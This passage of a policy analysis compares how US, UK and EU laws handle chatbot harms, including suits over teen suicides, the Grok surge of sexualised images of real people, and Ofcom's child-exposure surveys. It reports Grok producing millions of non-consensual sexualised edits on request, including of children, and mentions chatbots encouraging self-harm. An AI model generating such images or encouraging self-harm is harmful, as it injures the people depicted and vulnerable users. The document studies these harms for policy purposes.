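A removal deadline should be easier to enforce than a duty of care. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. To prove a breach, it mainly needs to know when the platform received the request and when it removed the image.

Penalties apply to each violation, so the total also grows with the number of failures. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 valid requests, a platform that missed the deadline for 1% of them could in theory owe $5 million. The FTC would not have to judge the platform's whole moderation system.

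Enforcement still requires some judgement, because the platform may dispute whether a request was valid and the Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies. The deadline also does not help a victim who does not know the image exists. Platforms have had to meet it only since 19 May 2026, so there is less than seven months of enforcement to compare with Ofcom's record.

The AI Act's enforcement record for general-purpose models is even shorter. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their makers, demand documents, test models and restrict their sale. If a case opened that month took as long as the one that led to X's first fine, it would end in August 2028. Enforcement of the marking rule and the bans depends largely on each country appointing and funding an authority.

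### Negligence suits against chatbot makers

Families in the United States have sued AI companies without waiting for a regulator to act. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its companion chatbot, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company, and her claims included negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others.

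In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California over conversations their son had with ChatGPT before his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. More families sued the company that November.

These suits have advantages over a regulator's case because the claimant can obtain the company's internal documents through the court, and the defendants usually have assets in the country where a court would order payment. But the claimant, unlike Ofcom, has to prove that the company's carelessness caused a particular death or injury, which is difficult when the person was already in distress.

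A settlement can compensate a family without establishing how much care a chatbot maker must take. California's SB 243 makes part of that standard easier for later claimants to prove. If an operator has no protocol for dealing with suicidal users, for example, an injured user can point to a breach of the statute without having to persuade a jury that a careful company would have had one.

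## One harm under several laws: sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images, often by altering photographs of real people. Britain and the EU opened investigations under duties of care, and other governments blocked the service. During 2026, new British offences and an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. These laws can therefore be compared on the same facts, although the main investigations are unfinished.

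### What Grok users could do

Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and owns X, where the chatbot has a public account. A new editing feature let X users ask that account to alter someone's photograph, and Grok then posted the result publicly. A request as short as "put her in a bikini" was enough, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself replied that she had not given permission and wanted it deleted immediately.

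*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that interest in Grok surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images on X in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

### How researchers counted the images

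Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* reports on images that Bouchaud collected for the research group AI Forensics around the start of the surge. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classified a random sample with the help of AI.

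| Researchers | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |

Conger and colleagues applied their percentage to the 4.4 million images and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and scaled that up to about 4.6 million images, for an estimate of 3 million. CCDH judged that 101 images in the sample sexualised children, which scales up to about 23,000.

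The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, but the sample was large enough to make it fairly stable. Repeated random samples of the same size would usually give estimates between about 19,000 and 28,000. Misjudging people's ages could cause a larger error.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Many such images are legal, and the definition does not depend on whether the person consented. Vergnolle overstates CCDH's finding by describing it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images of children, which is a broader category than abuse material as the law defines it.

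Even with these uncertainties, the scale was very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

### What X changed, and why

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares his picture and use of the feature surges |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X |
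| 8 January | X limits image-making through Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation, and X bars requests to Grok's account for real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that, before X changed anything, Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes. The chatbot writes posts for that account, so the promise may not have come from the company.

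The paywall of 8 January greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism (2026) noted that anyone who paid could still use the feature to undress people, while Grok's web version still produced graphic images for free. The restriction of 14 January was much stronger. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

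The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still let users make sexual content in private, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed real people in images. These checks are almost a year old, so they are poor evidence of what Grok does now.

Official pressure probably contributed to the changes. X introduced the paywall three days after Ofcom first contacted it, and The Decoder reports that X widened the restrictions after official investigations had begun. But victims were protesting publicly at the same time, and neither X nor xAI answered The New York Times's request for comment, so the timing does not show which kind of pressure worked. X also had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement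 in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

Whatever the cause, X acted before any regulator had reached a decision, but its response was still slow for the people in the pictures. At the average rate that Conger and colleagues estimated, Grok would have posted about 600,000 sexualised images of women in the three days between Ofcom's first contact and the paywall.

### The investigation under the UK duty

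On 5 January Ofcom asked X to explain how people had shared the images on such a scale. A week later it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and had taken adequate steps against them. It sent X legally binding requests for information the week after that.

By its update of 14 October, nine months later, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case. Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved the user was an adult could still access some pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's compliance with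 its duties to protect children, without making any finding on them.

Ofcom is now concentrating on illegal content and was still gathering evidence in October. It promised another update before the end of 2026. The case still includes X's risk assessment, which the safe harbour does not cover, so X cannot defend that part by showing that it followed the codes.

The case also concerns how quickly X removed illegal images once it knew about them. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, a week after the sample period ended. This suggests slow removal, but Ofcom would have to establish which of those images were illegal and when X learned of them.

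The investigation does not cover illegal images that people made with standalone Grok, because the Act's main duties do not apply to a private exchange with a chatbot. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, can investigate both X and standalone Grok. On 3 February it opened an investigation into how X and xAI used personal data to develop and run Grok, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images.

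### The investigation under the EU duty

The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The EU duty covers more of the January images than the UK's duty on illegal content. A picture edited to show a woman in a bikini may be lawful in some EU countries, but thousands of such pictures targeting women who object could still contribute to gender-based violence or harm the women's well-being. The Commission can therefore consider the images together without proving that each one was illegal.

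The allegation that X launched Grok's functions without first sending the Commission the required risk assessment should be fairly easy to resolve, because the Commission must know whether it received one. X could still argue that no assessment was due, because the functions had no critical impact on the platform's risks or because nobody could have foreseen that impact.

Bouchaud's sample is some evidence that X could have foreseen the problem. Six of its eight days came before Musk's post, which suggests that people were already using Grok this way. However, many of the images may come from the last two days, which were busier.

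The Commission had not reached a final decision by 3 December, more than ten months after opening the case. If this case takes two years, as the one that led to X's first fine did, the decision will come in January 2028.

### Countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, within two weeks of the surge and before Ofcom opened its formal investigation. Both restored access by early February, after X gave assurances about safeguards.

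A block is fast because no regulator has to judge the company's risk assessment first. But it also cuts off every lawful use of the chatbot, and people can often get round it with a VPN. The main benefit of the blocks may have been bargaining power, since they gave X a reason to offer changes in return for access. However, X was already facing pressure from several governments, so it is hard to say how much the blocks added.

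Britain could not have acted in the same way, because Ofcom would have needed a court order. Ofcom said in February that the law sets a high bar for such orders, and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

### The new offences in Britain

When the surge began, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime in Britain, even if the image was made with AI. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult became a crime only on 6 February. The law was already stricter on sexual images of children, and banned possessing them, whether real or artificial.

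The new offence of requesting an image closes a gap that Grok exposed. Because Grok's account published the pictures, a user could argue that he had only typed a request and had shared nothing. Under the new offence, prosecutors can rely on the request. They can also use the offence against someone who makes an image privately with standalone Grok, where Ofcom's powers are weak.

Some bikini pictures may still be legal. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 treats breasts and buttocks as exposed if only underwear covers them, but it is less clear how far this extends to swimwear.

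The Crime and Policing Act added offences aimed at the supply of tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors would still have to find the person behind a nudification site and prove the offence to the criminal standard, which is slow when that person is anonymous or abroad. Criminal law is also poorly suited to stopping hundreds of thousands of images a day, because each case deals with a few people and the tool keeps running in the meantime.

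### What the EU ban says

The EU added its ban to an amendment of the AI Act that was already under negotiation. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported this, while Finland warned that new prohibitions would make the law less predictable and could delay the amendment, which had to pass before August. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced that negotiators had agreed on the text on 7 May. The ban began to apply on 2 December, eleven months after the surge.

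The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Under both clauses, a provider breaks the law by offering a system in either of two situations:

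1. Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

In the first situation, the rule is a plain ban, which covers a site that advertises undressing women. The rule in the second is much closer to a duty of care and would usually apply to a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok. The regulation's introductory text mentions filters, training the model to refuse and systems for detecting abuse, but the provider chooses which to use. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. A regulator would therefore have to argue about whether xAI had done enough, as Ofcom must with X.

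The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, medical uses, or edits that leave the person no more exposed, such as brightening an image. It also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity.

That last exception would have mattered a great deal in January, because a picture in which Grok put a woman in an ordinary bikini would normally fall outside the ban, even if she objected. The ban would cover a picture that showed her naked or in a sexual act. The three estimates don't separate these two kinds of picture, so nobody can calculate from them how many the ban would have covered.

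### Gaps in the ban

The ban mostly does not cover individual users. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the prohibited material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo for his own amusement may commit a crime under national law, but he probably does not breach the AI Act.

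In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) identified another gap, which concerns websites that lead people to nudification tools. They searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 22 members, they found a "gateway" page that placed a link to a nudification tool beside the member's biography or portrait. These pages don't generate images, so a ban on offering AI systems may not cover them.

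Shultz and colleagues also want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone can retrain such a model to remove the developer's safeguards. If that takes significant technical work, the original developer has not breached the ban, and whoever retrained the model may be hard to find. Shultz and colleagues add that EU law sets no fixed deadline for taking the images down, whereas the US and UK now require removal within 48 hours.

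Enforcement had barely started when the ban took effect. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. Together the ten had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, but others can easily check whether the sites are online.

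The ban has been in force for one day, which is too short a time to judge it. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they stop such tools from spreading. But its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that a national regulator said in June that the division of work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office was not fully settled.

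### Better enforcement or a new ban

Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best response when the Commission could enforce the existing ones more vigorously. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk, and she argues that safeguards were deliberately left out of Grok for speed, edginess and market value. Marsh, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in *Sexualized images on X*, says the problem goes beyond Grok. X also carries posts inviting people to see their neighbours undressed, and Marsh says it blocked the group's research into the problem. A ban on one kind of tool would not stop a platform from promoting others or obstructing the people who study them.

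The case for a ban is that the older laws left some tools out. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law". Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act can deal with Grok inside X but may not cover a separate nudification app, in which case enforcing the Act more strictly would not help.

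The table compares how far each law covers the two versions of Grok and the most common kind of disputed picture.

| Law | Grok on X | Standalone Grok | Adult edited into a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK duty on illegal content | Yes | Not for images made in private | Only if the law treats the image as intimate |
| EU duty on systemic risk | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if such images add to a systemic risk |
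| EU ban | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Normally no |
| UK offences of creating or requesting | Yes, against the user | Yes, against the user | Only if the law treats the image as intimate |

For Grok on X, the argument for better enforcement is stronger. The existing duty under the EU's Digital Services Act covers more of the images than the ban does, and it applied before the feature launched. The new law's introductory text also makes that Act's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for judging AI built into a very large platform, although the AI Office can still enforce the ban afterwards. X left Grok out of those assessments, so the ban will work better there if the Commission first makes X include it.

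A weakness of this argument is that no regulator has yet found that X breached its duty over Grok. Until one does, X can argue that its assessment was adequate and that it responded quickly to misuse it had not expected. Other companies would also learn from a decision against X what they must do before adding an image editor.

A ban was needed for standalone tools. Nudification sites have no lawful purpose that requires a careful risk assessment, and a regulator can often tell what they are for from their advertising. The ban also gives the EU a way to act on Grok's own app, where the January reports described some of the most graphic images.

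The EU already had a faster tool for emergencies on X itself. Article 70 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission order interim measures against a very large platform during a case, if the matter is urgent and the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. The Commission could have ordered X to switch off Grok's editing of real people's photographs and leave the rest of X running. But it opened its Grok case only on 26 January, after X had restricted the feature. Ofcom cannot order interim action itself, although the emergency power it suggested in October would let it.

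## Measuring whether harm fell, and revising the law

An investigation can establish whether a firm broke the law, but not whether people are safer. Section 63 of the Online Safety Act therefore requires Ofcom to review how common content harmful to children is and how severely it harms them. Ofcom must report at least every three years, and published its first report, *Report on content harmful to children*, on 22 October 2026.

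Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the children's duties, which began in July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe.

### How Ofcom measures exposure

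Ofcom tracks exposure with a survey called the Children's Online Safety Tracker. It recruits children through parents who belong to online survey panels. Children aged 11 to 17 see a list of up to 20 kinds of harmful content, described in simple words, and pick those they have seen or heard in the past four weeks.

The October report was due to include the third round of this survey. Ofcom compared the first two rounds in May in its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), which shows how such a comparison works. The "most harmful kinds" in the table are pornography and content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

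| | March–April 2025, before the duties | November–December 2025, four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children surveyed | 1,396 | 1,625 |
| Saw any listed harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| Saw one of the most harmful kinds | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

### What the comparison can show

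Two random samples will differ a little even if nothing has changed. For a share *p* and samples of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> children, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)). Weighting the answers to match the population makes the samples less precise, so Ofcom's *Children’s Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2* treats them as if they had 1,186 and 1,539 children. With those sample sizes and *p* at 70%, the threshold is 3.5 percentage points.

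The rise from 70% to 73% is below that threshold, so it could be chance. The true change probably lay between a fall of half a point and a rise of six and a half points, which makes a large fall in the first four months unlikely. But the survey could easily miss a small fall in exposure. It would detect a fall of 3.5 points only about half the time, and a fall of about five points 80% of the time.

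Even the three-point rise may partly result from the method. The second survey added two newer kinds of content, and Ofcom excluded from the comparison 27 children who had seen only those kinds. Such children would have been counted in the first survey as having seen nothing harmful. Counting them that way in the second would lower its figure to about 72%.

The headline figure also says nothing about how often each child sees harmful content. Suppose 70 children in 100 see 20 harmful posts a month, and a safer feed cuts that to ten. Exposure has halved, but the survey still reports 70%. (These figures are invented.)

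The fall in upsetting content from 29% to 24% is statistically significant. Ofcom thinks it may reflect a decline in the worst material, but warns that children may misremember what they saw and how they felt. The rise in bullying content was only just significant, and when a survey tracks many measures, a few will usually cross the threshold by chance.

The most important limitation is that nobody knows what would have happened without the Act. If exposure would otherwise have risen to 80%, holding it at 70% would be a considerable success. William (2026) reported the October finding under the headline *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, which is a stronger conclusion than the comparison supports.

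### Why exposure did not fall

One explanation is that the duty has failed to change the services children use most. About a third of children who had seen harmful content said they came across it while scrolling their feed. In May, neither TikTok nor YouTube had committed to significant changes to reduce the harmful content children see, and both said their feeds were already safe, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). If the feeds stayed much the same, we would not expect exposure to fall much.

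The same facts also fit the view that enforcement came too late to affect the survey results. In May, Ofcom was still examining information from Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and threatened action if they were breaking their duties, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. By early October it had not fined any of the three under the Act. If this view is right, exposure should fall once Ofcom forces the companies to change their feeds, which later surveys can test. But a duty that needs years of enforcement before large firms respond has a serious weakness, even if it works eventually.

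Sir Jeremy Wright's explanation is that new harms offset the gains. The tracker gives this limited support. Ofcom compared the same kinds of content before and after the duties began, so a wholly new kind of harm could not have raised the figure. AI could still have increased a kind already on the list, for example by making bullying images easier to produce, but the tracker does not record whether AI made the content a child saw.

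The overall figure may also hide opposite changes on different services. Ofcom found that, among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share fell from 32% to 25% on YouTube and from 30% to 23% on Facebook. Finding out what YouTube and Facebook had changed, if anything, would probably be more informative than another national average.

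Some changes so far have been procedural. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* found that 27% of children who reported harmful content heard that the service would look into it, up from 13% before the duties, but that services removed less of the reported content. This looks like compliance in form only, though the later figures probably rest on about 140 children because so few report content. Digital Watch's *Online Safety Act brings progress, but UK children still face harm online* reports that a separate study by the charity Internet Matters found more visible safety features but no major improvement in children's safety.

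Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, says pressure on platforms has brought significant improvements, particularly against grooming. The tracker's headline figure would not show the improvements against grooming, because grooming is not on its list of harmful content.

### What age checks changed

The requirement for age checks has changed firms' behaviour much more visibly. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. All of Britain's ten most popular pornography sites now have checks, as do most of the top 100. But having a check does not prove that it is good enough, and Ofcom later investigated Pornhub's provider.

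The number of age checks measures what firms did, so evidence about children must come from other sources. YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children* reports Ofcom's finding that 8% of online children tried to reach pornography. Half of them reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Many of these children probably gave up when they met an age check.

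These results seem to come from software that tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. If so, the 8% represents only about 56 children. According to Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report*, the tracking began in October 2025, after the duties had started, so it has no earlier data for comparison. In the separate tracker survey that winter, 11% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing pornography online in the past four weeks.

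Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 pornography services, so the top 100 are only 0.5% of the total, but they get a far larger share of the visits.

### Side effects

Age checks were not prohibitively expensive for pornography sites, but Ofcom found that many sites lost visitors sharply after adding them, which cut their advertising income, while some sites without checks gained visitors. A regulator that is slow to act against sites without checks therefore rewards them for breaking the law. Some adults have also turned to VPNs.

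The Act has also led some services to close or leave. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, cited legal risk when announcing that it would shut before the illegal-content duties began, though the forum stayed open. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, cited the Act when it blocked UK users in July 2025, which cut off their access to lawful models as well as harmful ones.

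Such cases do not show how common closures are. The Act covers more than 100,000 sites and apps, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey*. The survey asked firms what they had done because of the Act and what made compliance difficult, but such a survey is likely to miss firms that have already closed or left. Researchers could get a better count by taking a list of services drawn up before the duties began and checking which still serve British users.

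### What nobody has measured about chatbots

Ofcom found in November that eight in ten children use AI chatbots, but this figure doesn't measure harm. In an earlier survey, which may not be comparable, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI. Of those, 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", which is about 6% of the whole age group.

The tracker would probably miss much of the harm from those conversations. Its second round listed 17 services, from Discord to Roblox, and none was an AI chatbot. It asked about videos, pictures, written posts, comments and things children had heard. A child whose chatbot had encouraged her to skip meals might not think of a private reply as any of these. The tracker also does not ask children whether someone has made a sexualised image of them, so it would not count a girl whose classmates had altered her photo with AI.

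Adding chatbots to the list would help with common harms but not with rare, severe ones. Suppose one child in 1,000 who uses a chatbot gets a reply encouraging self-harm in a given month. Among a million children, 800,000 would use chatbots and 800 would get such a reply. A survey of 1,600 children would find about one. (The rate of one in 1,000 is invented.)

Measuring that harm would take other methods, such as running the same simulated conversations on each new model and obtaining counts from providers. Ofcom cannot use the Online Safety Act to get those counts for chatbots outside the Act's scope.

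### New rules for under-16s

The British government announced further rules on 15 June 2026, without waiting for Ofcom's October report and less than 11 months after the children's duties began. The rules would stop certain social media services from serving under-16s and require a wider range of services to keep under-16s away from risky features, such as livestreaming and contact with strangers. The government expects to put regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in spring 2027.

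Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 already required ministers to impose some restriction on under-16s, by age or by feature (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*). Ministers had also looked at Australia, which introduced its own under-16s ban in 2025. The government's planned rules for AI chatbots, such as compulsory breaks, are narrower and apply to all under-18s.

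These restrictions add prescriptive rules to the existing duty. The duty allows a platform to admit a 14-year-old if it does enough to protect her, but the ban requires the platform to keep her out however safe its feed is. The regulator no longer has to argue about whether the feed is safe, but a child who gets past the age check may find a service whose operator no longer plans for users her age. The duty will still matter for her, and for 16- and 17-year-olds.

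The ban depends on age checks that can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) presents the pornography results as evidence that good checks work and will be vital to the new restrictions. But pornography checks only have to separate adults from children, and many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or bank card to prove their age. Platforms' own age limits have not worked well, since 90% of 8- to 12-year-olds use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or over.

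The ban should be easier to evaluate than the duty, because 16- and 17-year-olds can serve as a comparison group. If exposure fell by 13 points among 13- to 15-year-olds and by three points among 16- and 17-year-olds, the ban's effect would be roughly ten points. With about 700 younger and 500 older teenagers in each survey, as in the tracker's second round, Ofcom could detect an effect of about seven points. The estimate would be too low if the ban also reduced older teenagers' exposure, for example because their younger friends had left.

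Ministers have also used the threat of a rule. In June they gave industry three months to plan ways to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Apple and Google offered changes, including blocking such images instead of blurring them. In September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs that the changes did not "meet the scale of this crisis" and promised legislation, according to Hansard. She added that the government would reconsider whether a law was needed if firms built the protections first. That gives firms a reason to act early, but they could also offer just enough to delay the law.

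### Ways to keep a law current

The table compares how long three methods of updating a law have taken. Outcome targets are a fourth method, which the Online Safety Act does not use.

| Method | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Ofcom's advice on body stigma and depression content | 18 months from identifying the harms to recommending a change |
| Power to amend by regulation | Two new priority offences | Six months from the change to Ofcom's revised documents |
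| Response to an incident | The EU ban on nudification tools after the Grok surge | Eleven months from the surge to the ban |

A review date forces the regulator to examine the evidence even when there is no scandal. Ofcom identified body stigma and depression content as harmful in April 2025, asked for evidence in February 2026 and recommended stricter treatment in October. In the tracker's second round, 45% of children had seen at least one of the two kinds of content. According to Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation*, services would have to control children's access to this material more closely, but only after ministers change the Act's list. A three-year review cycle is far too slow for AI products that change every few months, although Ofcom can report sooner.

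Even after ministers amend a law by regulation, firms cannot fully adapt until the regulator updates its documents. When ministers added encouraging serious self-harm to the priority offences, Ofcom combined it with encouraging suicide as a single kind of harm for firms to assess. The power to amend a law by regulation works best for narrow changes like this one, because Parliament has little chance to amend the details.

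An incident creates political support for a change and shows lawmakers what went wrong. It can also lead them to write a rule that addresses only that incident. A law could instead require a review within a fixed time after a serious incident and let the regulator decide whether a new rule is needed. This would work only if someone outside the company could report the incident, since the company may have an incentive to call it minor.

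Outcome targets would bring the law closer to Woods and Perrin's original proposal, in which a company whose measures failed to reduce harm had to make a new plan. Parliament could, for example, aim to cut the share of children who see the most harmful kinds of content from 30% to 20% within two years. The tracker could easily detect a nationwide fall of that size.

Ofcom could not hold each company to such a target. Only 14% of the 11- to 17-year-olds in the second round, about 230 children, used X, and about six in ten of them had seen harmful content there. With samples that small, Ofcom could not reliably detect a change of less than about nine percentage points. It would need a much larger survey or figures from X itself, but a company with a target to meet has an incentive to undercount harm. According to CARE, Ofcom is exploring new inspection powers to check what platforms tell it.
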